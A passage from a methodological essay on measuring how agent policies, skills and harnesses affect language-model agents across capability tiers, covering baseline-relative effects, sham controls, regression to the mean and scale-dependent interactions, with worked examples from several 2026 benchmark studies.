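Which estimate is closer depends on how much of the difference in length comes from capability, which can't be determined from votes alone. Li and colleagues acknowledge this limit, calling their analysis observational and noting that length and quality may have a common cause. For instance, a model that explains its reasoning step by step may write longer answers that are also more often correct.

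In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) looked for signs of which account is right in 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a similar website run by the French government. Adjusting for formatting, length and language moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places in the ranking. This adjustment should bring the ranking closer to capability benchmarks that involve no votes if these features only mislead voters, and move it further away if they reflect quality.

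Adjusting the ranking did not clearly strengthen or weaken its correlation with benchmarks. Across 38 models, the raw ranking had a correlation of 0.717 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Adjusting for formatting lowered it to 0.703, and adjusting for everything lowered it to 0.635. The formatting adjustment also lowered the correlation with each of six narrower benchmarks, but all seven of its changes were small enough to be chance. The index comparison left out some of the models with the most striking changes in rank, such as GPT-5.3, which style control lifted from 47th place to 1st on the live site.

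The estimated reward for any one feature also depended on which others were in the formula. When Zilinskas and colleagues adjusted only for formatting, a typical increase in bold text was associated with 20.4% higher odds of winning. When they added length and language, the figure for the same contests was 11.0%. It fell to 3.1% in longer conversations, so a single $\gamma$ probably doesn't fit all contests. They recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side, so that readers can at least see which models' positions depend on the adjustment.

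An experiment that varies style while holding content fixed would give stronger evidence, but length is difficult to vary without changing content. *JudgmentBench* (2026) had people judge pairs of outputs in which the longer one was nearly always the one built to be better. The researchers then reversed the lengths and asked the same people to judge again. They concluded that even this did not separate a bias towards length from real quality, since a longer output may contain more useful analysis, and rewriting an output to a new length may change its quality in other ways.

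Adjusting agents' success rates for the number of tokens they use creates the same problem. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, the median failed run produced 1.6 to 2.0 times as many tokens as the median successful run of the same model in the same harness. A regression on these data would associate long runs with failure, so the adjustment would raise the success rates of agents that run long. Yet in AISI's experiments, allowing more tokens improved performance on many tasks. The likely explanation is that agents take longer and fail more often on hard tasks. Token counts, tool calls and checks arise while the agent works, so they can result from its capability, its policy or the difficulty of the task. An instruction or a token limit is set before the run starts, so it is much safer to adjust for.

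## Measuring a policy against each model's own baseline

An evaluator who sets the instructions doesn't have to adjust for them afterwards. The evaluator can run each model on the same tasks with a policy and without it, and subtract one result from the other. Let $H_0$ be a baseline harness and $H_\pi$ the same harness with the policy $\pi$ added. The *baseline-relative effect* of the policy on model $M$ is

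$$\delta_M = P(M, H_\pi) - P(M, H_0).$$

The software company's rule about reproducing bugs has an effect of +5 points on each model. Its instruction to review every fix has an effect of +5 points on the strong model and −3 on the weak one, so the interaction, $\delta_S - \delta_W$, is 8 points. If a tier contains several models, a policy's effect on that tier is the average of its effects on each model.

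### What the subtraction removes

We can write the result of one run of model $M$ on task $i$ as a sum:

$$y_{M,i} = \alpha_M + \beta_i + \gamma_{M,i} + a(\kappa_{M,i} + \iota_{M,i}) + s_M(t) + \varepsilon.$$

Here $a$ is 1 if the agent has the policy and 0 if it does not. The model's general strength is $\alpha_M$, the easiness of the task is $\beta_i$, and $\gamma_{M,i}$ is this model's particular knack for this task. The policy adds $\kappa_{M,i}$ through its content and $\iota_{M,i}$ by interrupting the agent or giving it more to read. The last two terms are the state of the model's service at time $t$ and chance. Subtracting a run without the policy from a run with it leaves

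$$\kappa_{M,i} + \iota_{M,i} + [s_M(t_1) - s_M(t_0)] + (\varepsilon_1 - \varepsilon_0).$$

Strength, difficulty and knack cancel, but difficulty and knack do so only because both runs used the same task. The content effect $\kappa$ remains, as it should. Any difference in $\kappa$ between models is the interaction.

The measured effect also includes any change in the service. Developers serve most strong models over the internet and can alter them without notice. If an update raises a model's success rate by 4 points between the baseline runs and the policy runs, the measured effect is 4 points too high. Comparing two tiers removes this error only if both models' success rates shifted by the same amount.

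The effect of interruption, $\iota$, is harder to remove. An agent that has to stop and read a message may recheck its work whatever the message says.

Subtracting a model's baseline score from its score under the policy cancels out its general strength. But a model that already passes nearly every task has little room to improve, so comparisons between stronger and weaker models depend partly on the scale used to measure improvement.

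### The procedure

1. Freeze the policy. Its wording, its triggers and the list of tasks should be final before the first run that counts, because trying many versions inflates the best score, as it does with harnesses.
2. Run every model with and without the policy on the same tasks, and change nothing else.
3. Randomise the order of the runs, so that changes in the service affect both conditions about equally.
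4. Check that the agents' behaviour changed.
5. Subtract within each model, task by task.
6. Only then compare the effects across tiers.

Freezing a policy before a comparison doesn't remove the effects of earlier tuning. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) compares two configurations of one harness with the same model weights, tasks and tools. The settings were fixed before the comparison but developed on the same families of benchmarks, so the result may be better than it would be on new tasks. The comparison also tests all the changes together, so it doesn't show the effect of any single rule.

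Without the fourth step, an evaluator may mistake an ignored policy for a useless one. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested "skills", packages of written instructions and scripts that an agent can load when it needs them. Across 87 tasks and 18 pairings of model and harness, skills raised the success rate by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points. *SkillsBench* also counted how often agents opened the skills supplied for a task. They usually did, so failure to find the skill explains few of the remaining failures.

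If some agents ignored the policy, the evaluator should still keep those runs. Dropping them would limit the policy condition to tasks where the policy is easy to follow, while the baseline would still include all tasks. Counting each run under its assigned condition follows the *intention-to-treat* rule from medical trials.

The fifth step can follow *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026), which simulates interacting language-model agents. The paper calculates the difference between rule and baseline within each configuration of model and background text, then averages the differences.

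The evaluator should also specify the comparison across tiers in advance. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), one coding agent did best on one model and a different agent did best on another. Because this pattern was noticed only after the data were collected, the paper presents it as a hypothesis to test, not a finding.

### The FIRE experiment

Agarwal and Jain (2026), in *FIRE*, followed most of this procedure and added controls for interruption. Both co-founded Failproof AI, which develops the software that applied the policies, so they have a financial interest in the result. They published the policies and the outcome of every attempt.

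The tasks come from Terminal-Bench 2.1, and the agent is OpenAI's Codex command-line agent running GPT-5.6 Luna, Terra or Sol, listed here in increasing order of price and success. The policies target failures that occur after the agent has done the hard part. In one task, the agent writes a working server, confirms that it responds, and stops. The server then shuts down with the agent's session, so the verifier finds nothing running.

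A policy for this case first checks whether the task description requires a service that must keep running, then monitors the agent's commands. If the agent tries to stop before it has both launched the server independently of its session and tested it in a later command, the harness makes it continue and instructs it to do both.

To write such policies, Agarwal and Jain ran the agent twice on each task without any policy and grouped the failures by cause, leaving out those that came from a lack of competence. After trying 13 configurations for Terra, they froze eight families of rules, none of which names a task.

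The main experiment covers the 14 tasks to which Terra's rules apply, and another 16 on which the rules should stay silent. Terra attempted each task twice under each of five conditions, in random order, for 300 attempts in all. The *sham* condition interrupts the agent at the same moments as the real policy, with generic review text of similar length. The other two controls tell the agent on every task to verify its work or to reconsider its solution. On the 14 eligible tasks, the results were:

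| Condition | Risky state arose | Policy or message triggered | Intended behaviour | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | 25 of 28 | none | 11 of 24 | 11 of 28 (39.3%) |
| Real policy | 26 of 28 | 25 of 28 | 22 of 24 | 17 of 28 (60.7%) |
| Timing-matched sham | 26 of 28 | 26 of 28 | 13 of 24 | 10 of 28 (35.7%) |
| Generic verification | 25 of 28 | 28 of 28 | 14 of 24 | 11 of 28 (39.3%) |
| Reconsideration | 24 of 28 | 28 of 28 | 12 of 24 | 12 of 28 (42.9%) |

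Agarwal and Jain had chosen the contrast between the real policy and the sham as their primary test, and the difference was +25.0 points (95% interval 7.1 to 46.4, p = 0.061). The contrast with no policy was +21.4 points (7.1 to 35.7, p = 0.032). They calculated the p-values by randomly flipping the sign of each task's difference many times and counting how often a gap at least as large appeared. The interval for the primary contrast excludes zero, but its p-value is above the usual 0.05 threshold. The two methods can disagree like this with only 14 tasks. The effect is probably real but could be much smaller than 25 points.

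The evidence that behaviour changed is stronger. The same programs, written before the experiment, searched the command logs from every condition for the intended behaviour. They could not classify four attempts in each condition. The risky state arose about equally often in every condition, but only the real text reliably produced the right response to it. The sham interrupted the agent as often as the real text did but barely changed its behaviour.

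Of the 22 attempts that showed the right behaviour under the real policy, only 12 passed. In a task that required reimplementing a program, the agent made the required comparison in both attempts but failed because it could not work out the missing part. Of the other six attempts under the real policy, four of them uncoded, five passed. Comparing "followers" with the rest would therefore make the policy look harmful, which is why runs should be grouped by the policy they were assigned, whether or not the agent followed it.

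The real policy never intervened on the silent tasks, and its 21 passes in 32 attempts are almost the same as the baseline's 20. Generic verification got 16 passes, so telling an agent to verify everything may do some harm.

### Weak points in the FIRE comparison

The random order broke down in the second round because the provider limited the number of requests and many attempts had to run again later. In that round, 25 of the 30 baseline results come from the original runs, while every result for the other conditions comes from recovery runs. Drift between the runs may therefore affect the comparison with no policy. It is less likely to affect the primary contrast, between the real policy and the sham, because nearly all of those attempts come from the same recovery run.

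The sham differs from the real policy in blocking as well as in content. Two of the real families block a command outright, while the sham only sends a message at those points, because repeated blocking without a reason could leave the agent stuck. On the database tasks, where blocking matters most, 4 of 4 attempts passed under the real policy and 2 of 4 under the sham. The service tasks account for more of the gap, with 7 of 12 attempts passing under the real policy and 3 of 12 under the sham.

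A more basic problem is that the messages contain some know-how. "Check the server before you stop" is a policy in the sense used here, but an instruction to launch the server in a new session with its input and output redirected also tells the agent how to do the job. Terra evidently had much of this knowledge already, since it showed the intended behaviour in 11 of 24 attempts without any policy. Still, the sham can't show whether the messages reminded the agent of something it knew or taught it something new. A control that gave the agent the same technical advice at the start of the task, with no later interruption, would help distinguish the two.

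The same problem is worse for policies that call on a second model. In *Knowing When to Intervene*, Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026) let GPT-6 Luna check the actions proposed by agents in a simulated customer-service job. The agents ran on smaller models, either GPT-5 nano or Claude Haiku 5.5. The gain from a review policy is defined relative to never reviewing, so it is a baseline-relative effect. But when GPT-6 Luna replaces a bad action proposed by GPT-5 nano, the gain also reflects GPT-6 Luna's ability. To measure the effect of checking alone, the evaluator would need each model to review its own proposed actions.

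However, their design uses a coin toss at every proposed action to decide whether a review takes place, so one set of runs can be used to estimate the effects of many policies, such as reviewing only order cancellations. Sawarni and colleagues used 2,280 such runs to estimate the gains from nine policies for the GPT-5 nano agent, then tested each policy directly in 456 new runs. All nine gains were positive by both methods, and for eight of them the direct estimate fell within the 95% interval from the coin-toss runs. Estimating gains from the coin-toss runs requires an assumption about how the effect of a review depends on what happened earlier in the run.

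### Other sham controls

A sham can control for length as well as timing. In *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026) gave customer-service agents a written plan for each task. The sham was shuffled words from the store's rules, with the same word count and packaging as the plan. Across four models, the plan raised success by 7.17 points over the sham (90% interval 1.15 to 13.36). A harmful sham would have inflated the plan's apparent benefit, but the shuffled words did no visible harm. Success was 1.89 points higher with them than with no added text, with an interval that includes zero. However, shuffled words are a less demanding control than FIRE's generic advice because the agent could not act on them.

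In 25 of the 265 pairs, at least one of the two conversations ended before the agent received the text. Zhang, Xu and Chen kept these pairs, as intention-to-treat analysis requires. Leaving them out would have changed the estimate only slightly, to 7.50 points.

Two models with similar baselines may not respond similarly to a policy. Without added text, Qwen succeeded in 10.2% of its attempts and Kimi in 11.6%. Compared with the sham, the plan raised Qwen's success rate by 13.3 points and lowered Kimi's by 1.5. None of the effects on individual models is statistically significant after correction for testing several models, so part of the difference may be due to chance.

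For some policies, an evaluator can get a baseline from the same runs. In another experiment by Zhang, Xu and Chen, the model read the end of its own finished conversation and decided whether to reject the result. Ignoring those rejections gives exactly what would have happened without the check. This works only because the check comes after the agent has finished and can't affect its work. The share of runs that ended in an accepted wrong result fell from 57.2% to 21.0%, but the check also rejected 17% of the correct results. Comparing with separate baseline runs gave a drop 1.1 points larger because of differences between the runs.

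İşcan (2026), in *Form, Not Content?*, proposes that a policy must beat both the baseline and a placebo that keeps the policy's form but removes its content. İşcan applied this rule to small code models that received information about their earlier errors before trying again. On 40 difficult cases, with four attempts at each, the models solved 10 with the real error information and 12 with the placebo. Without the placebo comparison, a reader might have credited the error messages for the 10 newly solved cases.

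### The same policies in other tiers

Comparing a policy's effects across tiers requires using the same policy in each. Agarwal and Jain kept the service policy the same except for a small difference in how often it could remind the agent. Sol and Luna each attempted seven tasks three times with the policy and three times without it, on the same day. Two of the tasks were controls that both models already passed.

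| Model | Passed without policy | Passed with policy | Behaviour without policy | Behaviour with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | 11 of 21 | 19 of 21 | 8 of 21 | 16 of 21 |
| Sol | 7 of 21 | 19 of 21 | 5 of 21 | 20 of 21 |

The effect was +57 points for Sol and +38 for Luna. All five tasks that changed for Sol and all four that changed for Luna improved, giving p-values of 0.063 and 0.125, the lowest possible with so few changed tasks. This experiment had no sham control, so the effects may include some benefit from the interruption itself.

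The full benchmark is less useful for comparing tiers, because each model had its own set of policies. Agarwal and Jain ran all three models twice on each of 87 tasks.

| Model | Attempts passed | Effect (95% interval) | Tasks passed twice | Tasks with an intervention | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | 59.8% → 63.2% | +3.4 (−3.4 to 10.3) | 50.6% → 54.0% | 12 of 87 | −5.2% |
| Terra | 64.4% → 70.7% | +6.3 (−1.7 to 14.4) | 55.2% → 60.9% | 15 of 87 | +0.9% |
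| Sol | 75.3% → 80.5% | +5.2 (0.0 to 10.9) | 64.4% → 73.6% | 81 of 87 | +47.7% |

All three models improved, but none of the gains was estimated precisely enough to rule out zero. Sol's broader policies intervened on almost every task and raised its costs by nearly half, so comparing Sol's effect with Terra's does not separate the influence of the model from that of the policy. For Sol, the share of tasks passed at least once rose by only 1.2 points, while the share passed twice rose by 9.2. This supports Agarwal and Jain's view that policies mainly make a model more consistent at what it can already do.

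The policy and baseline runs took place on different dates, but Terra's results provide a rough check for drift in the service. Terra went from 10 passes to 20 on the 14 eligible tasks, and from 102 to 103 in 146 attempts on the other 73 tasks. A large change in the service would probably have affected those 73 tasks too.

### A purchasing question

On those 14 tasks, Terra with its policies passed 71.4% of its attempts, and Sol without policies passed 64.3%. Terra cost $7.19 and Sol $14.48. This comparison suits a buyer choosing between the two agents, but like the software company's first trial, it mixes the effects of model and policy. With $T$ for Terra and $S$ for Sol,

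$$P(T, H_\pi) - P(S, H_0) = \underbrace{[P(T, H_\pi) - P(T, H_0)]}_{+35.7} + \underbrace{[P(T, H_0) - P(S, H_0)]}_{-28.6} = +7.1.$$

Without policies, Sol leads Terra by 28.6 points. When each model has its own policies, Sol passes 85.7% and leads by 14.3 points. Terra leads only when it has policies and Sol does not.

The result is weak evidence even for advising a buyer. The 7.1-point lead amounts to two attempts out of 28, with a 95% interval from −21.4 to 35.7 points. The 14 tasks are also the ones Terra's policies cover, and Agarwal and Jain wrote those policies after studying Terra's failures. Over the whole benchmark, Terra with policies passes 70.7%, while unassisted Sol passes 75.3%. In the five-condition experiment, Terra with policies passed only 60.7% of attempts on the same 14 tasks. The saving is better supported than the lead, but it leaves out the cost of writing the policies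 because nobody recorded the hours. Agarwal and Jain say they do not claim Terra is generally superior.

SkillsBench reports the same kind of comparison. In one harness, DeepSeek V4 Pro passed 50.1% of attempts with skills, while Claude Opus 4.7 passed 42.1% without skills and 53.1% with them.

### A default is also a policy

The main objection to this approach is that no agent runs without a policy. The baseline harness includes instructions, and training gives every model habits. A model that already checks its work will gain little from an instruction to check it, however valuable checking is.

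Let $q_M$ be the share of runs in which the model does the intended thing without the policy, and $q'_M$ the share in which it does so with the policy. If doing it raises the chance of success by $b_M$ in the runs that change, then

$$\delta_M = (q'_M - q_M)\,b_M.$$

Suppose that checking its work raises either of two models' scores by 20 points, and that one model checks in 90% of runs by default while the other checks in 20%. An instruction that makes both check in every run raises the first model's average score by 2 points and the second's by 16. The instruction has a larger effect on the second model because it changes more of that model's runs, even though checking helps both models equally.

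FIRE's service policy raised Sol's success by 12 attempts and Luna's by 8, and it changed Sol's behaviour in 15 attempts and Luna's in 8. Dividing the added successes by the number of attempts with changed behaviour gives a $b_M$ of 0.8 for Sol and 1.0 for Luna. The policy therefore added more successes for Sol in total, but more for Luna per changed attempt. The larger total effect on Sol may come from Sol's habits rather than from any greater benefit of the behaviour. However, the samples are tiny, and the division assumes that the policy affects success only through the behaviour that the programs looked for.

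Whether this is a defect depends on the question. A company deciding whether to add an instruction needs $\delta_M$ as it is, habits included. A researcher who wants to know how much checking helps strong and weak models needs $b_M$, and can get closer to it by replacing the default with an opposite instruction, such as "submit your first attempt without checking it". If both models obey, they then start from about the same behaviour. However, nobody would use this baseline in practice, and if a model was trained to check, the opposite instruction may also disturb its behaviour in ways unrelated to checking.

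The default also depends on the harness. SkillsBench tested three models in their own developers' harnesses and in a common one, OpenHands. All three models gained more from skills in their developer's harness: 18.2 points against 11.1 in OpenHands for Claude Opus 4.7, 19.7 against 15.8 for GPT-5.5, and 24.8 against 19.0 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. An effect measured against a model's baseline is therefore specific to the harness, and an evaluator should report both the model and the harness.

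A baseline can also be unfair because of what the verifier counts. *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale* (2026) reports that skills raise scores by 5.5 to 22 points, with larger gains for smaller models. Most of the gain came from the part of the score that measures instruction-following. The agent without the skill never sees those instructions, so the comparison favours the agent with the skill by construction, as the paper acknowledges.

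### Tasks chosen because the baseline failed

Tasks that an agent failed by chance tend to go better the next time, just as models that land in a low tier by chance tend to do better when retested. This *regression to the mean* can make a policy look more effective than it is when it's tested on tasks the agent has failed, which is a natural choice because policies are meant to fix failures.

Suppose that half the tasks in a set have a success probability of 20% and half 80%. An evaluator runs each task twice and keeps those that failed both times. The harder tasks fail twice with probability 0.64 and the easier ones with probability 0.04, so the expected success rate on the next attempt is

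$$\frac{0.64 \times 0.2 + 0.04 \times 0.8}{0.64 + 0.04} \approx 24\%.$$

The score rises from 0% to 24% although nothing has changed.

FIRE's full results show how large this can be. Without policies, Terra failed 23 tasks both times and passed 48 both times. In the later runs with policies, it passed 35% of its attempts on the first group and 89% on the second. Measured on only one of these groups, the policies would appear to raise the pass rate by 35 points or lower it by 11. The policies intervened on 15 of the 87 tasks, so luck must account for a good part of both changes.

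The remedy is again to measure the effect on fresh runs, including a fresh baseline. Agarwal and Jain did this in the five-condition experiment. On the 14 eligible tasks, Terra's fresh baseline was 11 of 28, compared with 10 of 28 before, so regression to the mean explains little of the gain there. But the tasks came from the set they had used to write the policies, and the result may not carry over to new tasks.

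Selecting tasks can also create a difference between tiers. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving to Match Capabilities*, tested the effect of skills on seven models. Over all 607 tasks, every model gained a little, with no clear pattern by tier. They then selected 103 tasks, on which skills raised the scores of the strongest models by 29.2 points and those of the weakest by 1.2. The selection rule largely produced this difference, because a task qualified if the skill helped the strongest tier by at least 10 points and by at least 10 points more than the weakest tier. Where the strongest models already scored near the maximum, the rule used the middle tier instead. The 28-point gap shows that the sample contains such tasks, but not that skills generally help stronger models more.

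A later comparison in the same study avoids the problem. Yang and colleagues had a strong model rewrite the skills for three weak models, once with detailed guidance on how weak models fail and once with a single sentence asking for a skill that works for all models. The detailed guidance led to scores 5.1 to 6.0 points higher. Both versions ran on the same 103 tasks after the selection, so any rebound from bad luck should have raised both scores equally. In their experiments with several rounds of rewriting, they also reran the original skills in the same period, which guards against drift.

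SkillsBench has a milder form of selection. Its reviewers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, so its average gain of 16.6 points probably overstates what a skill does on a typical task. Selection distorts a comparison of tiers most when the tasks are drawn from one model's failures. Bad luck then makes that model's baseline too low but doesn't lower the others, so the policy will seem to help that model most.

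## When a policy's effect depends on the model

The software company's instruction to review every fix raises its strong model's score and lowers its weak model's. The table shows this interaction, with scores out of 100 bugs.

| | Without review | With review | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model | 72 | 77 | +5 |
| Weak model | 60 | 57 | −3 |
| Average of the two | 66 | 67 | +1 |
| Strong model's lead | 12 | 20 | +8 |

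The interaction is 8 points whether we subtract the two changes, 5 and −3, or the two leads, 20 and 12. So whenever a policy's effect depends on the model, the gap between the models also depends on the policy.

The effect on each model differs from the average of +1. An engineer who relied on that average and turned on reviewing only for the weak model would lose three fixes in every hundred.

### The answer depends on the scale

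Suppose another policy raises a weak model's success rate from 20% to 40% and a strong model's from 80% to 92%. Which model gains more depends on how we measure the gain. The weak model gains more percentage points (20 versus 12), but the policy eliminates a larger share of the strong model's failures (60% versus 25%).

| Measure of the gain | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 20 | 12 |
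| Growth in successes | 100% | 15% |
| Share of failures removed | 25% | 60% |
| Log-odds | 0.98 | 1.06 |
| $z$ (inverse of the cumulative normal distribution) | 0.59 | 0.56 |

The strong model gains slightly more in log-odds and the weak one slightly more in $z$, so the choice of scale, which researchers often treat as a matter of convenience, determines which model appears to gain more. A difference this small doesn't justify claiming that the policy suits one model better.

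Percentage points are the right measure for a company that sends a fixed number of bugs to each model, because they correspond directly to the number of extra fixes. The share of failures removed matters more when failures accumulate, as in a job made up of ten such tasks that must all succeed. If the outcomes are independent, the policy raises the strong model's chance of finishing the job from 11% to 43%. The weak model almost never finishes with or without the policy, so the strong model gains more even in percentage points.

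Log-odds are appropriate for a researcher who believes that a policy adds a fixed amount to an underlying ability, as a harness does in Ge and colleagues' formula. The scores in the example can't confirm this assumption.

Whatever the scale, a model's highest possible score may be below 100%. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports 15 errors in CORE-Bench Hard, a set of 45 tasks in which an agent reruns the code behind a scientific paper. Some tasks had wrong reference answers and some were unsolvable. If 8% of the tasks in our example were unsolvable, the strong model's 92% would be the highest possible score, and the policy would have removed every failure it could.

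### Interactions that no scale can remove

Switching between the scales in the table stretches some parts of the range and compresses others, but a higher success rate always stays higher. The review instruction therefore helps the strong model and harms the weak one on every scale, and no such rescaling can make the two effects equal.

The policy that raises the weak model from 20% to 40% and the strong one from 80% to 92%, by contrast, has effects of the same sign. They would be equal on a scale somewhere between log-odds and $z$. An interaction is *removable* if it disappears on some scale of this kind.

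An interaction can also be impossible to remove by changing the scale when the policy helps both models but changes which one is better. Suppose the policy raises one model from 20% to 92% and the other from 40% to 80%. The first model starts lower and ends higher, so its gain is larger on every scale.

For two models and one policy, a researcher can check whether the policy helps one model and hurts the other, and whether it reverses their ranking. If it does neither, a claim such as "this policy works better for weak models" has no definite meaning until the researcher specifies a scale for measuring performance.

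### A pooled effect that fits no model

In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had copies of a language model play a conflict game. In each period, two agents independently choose to attack or do nothing, and any attack ends the game. An agent does best by attacking a peaceful opponent and worst by staying peaceful while the opponent attacks.

Three variants each changed one condition. One added a third agent, another told the agents that the game would last exactly ten periods, and the last let them send public messages. Each model played 20 games under each condition. The baseline column is calculated from the pooled rates Chupilkin gives with each model left out in turn, and the other columns add the effects reported for each model to the baseline.

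| Games ending in war | Baseline | Third agent | Known end | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Gemini | 90% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 95% | 100% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet | 0% | 30% | 100% | 0% |
| All four | 65% | 81.3% | 100% | 42.5% |

Telling the agents when the game would end raised the war rate by 35 points on average. The effects on the individual models were 5, 10, 25 and 100 points, so the average doesn't describe any of them. Chupilkin also ran a regression, which again gave 35 points. It included a separate term for each model to account for their different starting levels, but it still estimated one effect shared by all the models.

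Chupilkin claims only that the effects have a consistent direction, and they do, since no condition raised the war rate for one model and lowered it for another. The sizes are harder to interpret because every model's war rate reached 100% when the end point was known, so each model's effect is the gap between its baseline and 100%. Log-odds don't help, because they have no finite value at 0% or 100%. FIRE's service policy similarly brought Sol and Luna to the same result, 19 passes in 21 attempts.

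Messages had no effect on Claude Sonnet, but it had started no wars in the baseline, so its rate of starting wars could not fall. An experimenter could test whether messages restrain Sonnet by adding them to the three-agent game, where that rate is 30%.

### Three harnesses on GAIA

Many evaluators expect a strong model to depend less on its harness than a weak one does. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, registered this prediction before collecting any data. GAIA tests general assistants with questions that require web research, file reading and several steps of reasoning. The experiment used 53 questions at Level 1 and 86 at the harder Level 2. It ran each of five models with each of three harnesses, with three attempts at every question.

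The ReAct harness is a single loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and using tools. In the planner–actor–rater harness, the same model writes a plan, carries it out and then judges the answer, which it can send back for more work. The planner–executor harness has the model write a plan without tools and then follow it, with no judging step. On Level 2, the success rates were:

| Model | ReAct | Planner–actor–rater | Planner–executor | Rater harness minus executor harness (95% interval) |
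|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 42.6% | 22.5% | +20.2 (11.6 to 28.7) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 62.0% | 59.7% | +2.3 (−4.7 to 9.7) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 69.8% | 65.5% | +4.3 (−1.6 to 10.5) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% | −10.9 (−18.6 to −3.5) |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% | −4.3 (−8.9 to 0.8) |

The last column compares the two harnesses that had identical tools. ReAct used a web browser instead of the search tool and had no text editor, so comparisons with it reflect differences in tools as well as in loop design.

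Haiku did 20 points better with the rater and Gemini 11 points worse. Both intervals exclude zero, so this interaction is probably real, and rescaling the scores can't remove it because the two effects have opposite signs. The rater harness leads by 2.3 points on average across the five models, but a developer who chose it for Gemini on that basis would lose 11 points. Unlike the other harness, the rater harness can also revise its plan, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the judging step.

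Starace tested the prediction about strong models by measuring the gap between each model's best and worst harness. On Level 1, the gap shrank as the Claude models got stronger, from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus, which fits the prediction. The gap also shrank in log-odds (1.12, 0.69 and 0.20), so Opus having less room to improve doesn't fully explain the pattern. On Level 2, however, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, with the largest for Opus. Starace concluded that harness effects differ between models, but not in the predicted direction.

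These gaps leave out 314 attempts by Claude models that ended in a software error. Counting the errors as failures changes the Level 2 gaps to 20, 10 and 14 points. Harness effects still differ between models, but Opus no longer has the largest gap. The errors came from the provider's interface and occurred only in the two planning harnesses, so counting them as failures makes those harnesses look worse than they are. But the errors tended to occur after the software had dropped earlier web pages from the record, which probably happened more in long attempts at hard questions. Leaving them out may therefore make the same harnesses look too good.

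Chance also inflates the gap between the best and worst harness. The gap can't be negative, so random variation makes it positive even when all the harnesses are equally good. Judging from the published intervals, three equally good harnesses would give GPT-5.5 a gap of about 4 points. Its actual gaps were 3.8 points on Level 1 and 5.8 on Level 2, so there is little evidence that the harness affects GPT-5.5's performance. Comparing two named harnesses, as in the table's last column, avoids this problem.

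A ceiling effect undermined another of the study's tests. Starace had predicted that planning would help most on questions with attached documents. But Gemini and GPT-5.5 already scored 100% with ReAct on the ten such questions in Level 2, so the planning harness could only match or lower their scores. Planning therefore appeared to help these models less on document questions than on others, regardless of its real value.

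### Prompts with more and less structure

In *It's Not the Capability*, Cho (2026) tested the related expectation that weaker models need more detailed instructions. The benchmark, HEAT-24, has 24 tasks, such as reading a settings file or repairing a small program. Six models attempted each task once with each of three prompts. The light prompt states the model's role and the task. The balanced prompt adds a four-step procedure and a list of files the model may change. The strict prompt has six stages, with success criteria and instructions for checking the work.

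| Model | Light | Balanced | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.8% | 58.3% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 87.5% | 75.0% | 91.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 95.8% | 95.8% | 87.5% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 0.0% | 58.3% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.2 | 16.7% | 4.2% | 20.8% |
| Gemma4 e2B | 91.7% | 91.7% | 91.7% |

Cho emphasises that the strict prompt hurt Gemini but helped Qwen3.5-122B. With the strict prompt, Gemini solved seven fewer tasks than with the light prompt, which is unlikely to be chance, but Qwen3.5-122B solved only one more. The contrast is much stronger between the light and balanced prompts, where Gemini solved nine fewer tasks with the balanced prompt and the small Qwen model solved fourteen more. This fits the expectation that weaker models need more structure, although Gemma, which is about as small, scored the same with every prompt.

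Gemini's failures also show that a longer prompt can lower a score without making the task harder. All 18 of its failures with the balanced and strict prompts were answers in the wrong format. Its success rate fell from 100% with the light prompt to 0% with the strict one on tasks that required inspecting a file and returning the result as structured data, but stayed at 100% on tasks that required editing or repairing a file. Cho infers that the model still understood the tasks but surrounded its answers with explanation. This is plausible because Gemini had solved the same tasks with the light prompt. However, the program that classified the failures could label an answer wrong only if it could parse it, so some of the badly formatted answers may also have been wrong.

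HEAT-24 offers little evidence about tiers of models, as Cho acknowledges, because three of its four tiers contain a single model. The fourth contains the three small models at the bottom of the table, and their average is misleading. It is 36% with the light prompt, 51% with the balanced one and 39% with the strict one, but the whole gain from the balanced prompt comes from Qwen. Llama did worse with it and Gemma was unaffected, so the average doesn't show that small models in general need a moderate amount of structure. The small models also ran with a limit of 4,096 tokens, which may have lowered their scores on tasks with long inputs or answers.

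### When the harness makes the decisions

τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, comes with four harnesses. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, ran Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o in all of them. Changing the harness moved a single model's score by as much as 26.7 points, and the gaps between models changed too. GPT-4o tied with Sonnet in one harness and finished last in another. But each combination had only 15 tasks and one attempt at each, so 26.7 points is four tasks. None of the differences was statistically significant, and the paper presents them only as estimates.

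The same paper's main experiment gives far clearer evidence because it varies whether the harness or the model makes the decisions. In ComtradeBench, an agent must collect trade records from a simulated website that sometimes fails or returns duplicates. The original harness retries failed requests, removes duplicates, fetches every page and submits the result, leaving the model little to decide. An alternative harness leaves all of this to the model. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues scored the submitted records against the true ones from 0 to 1, using five runs of one type of task for each pairing of model and harness.

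| Model | Harness decides | Model decides |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
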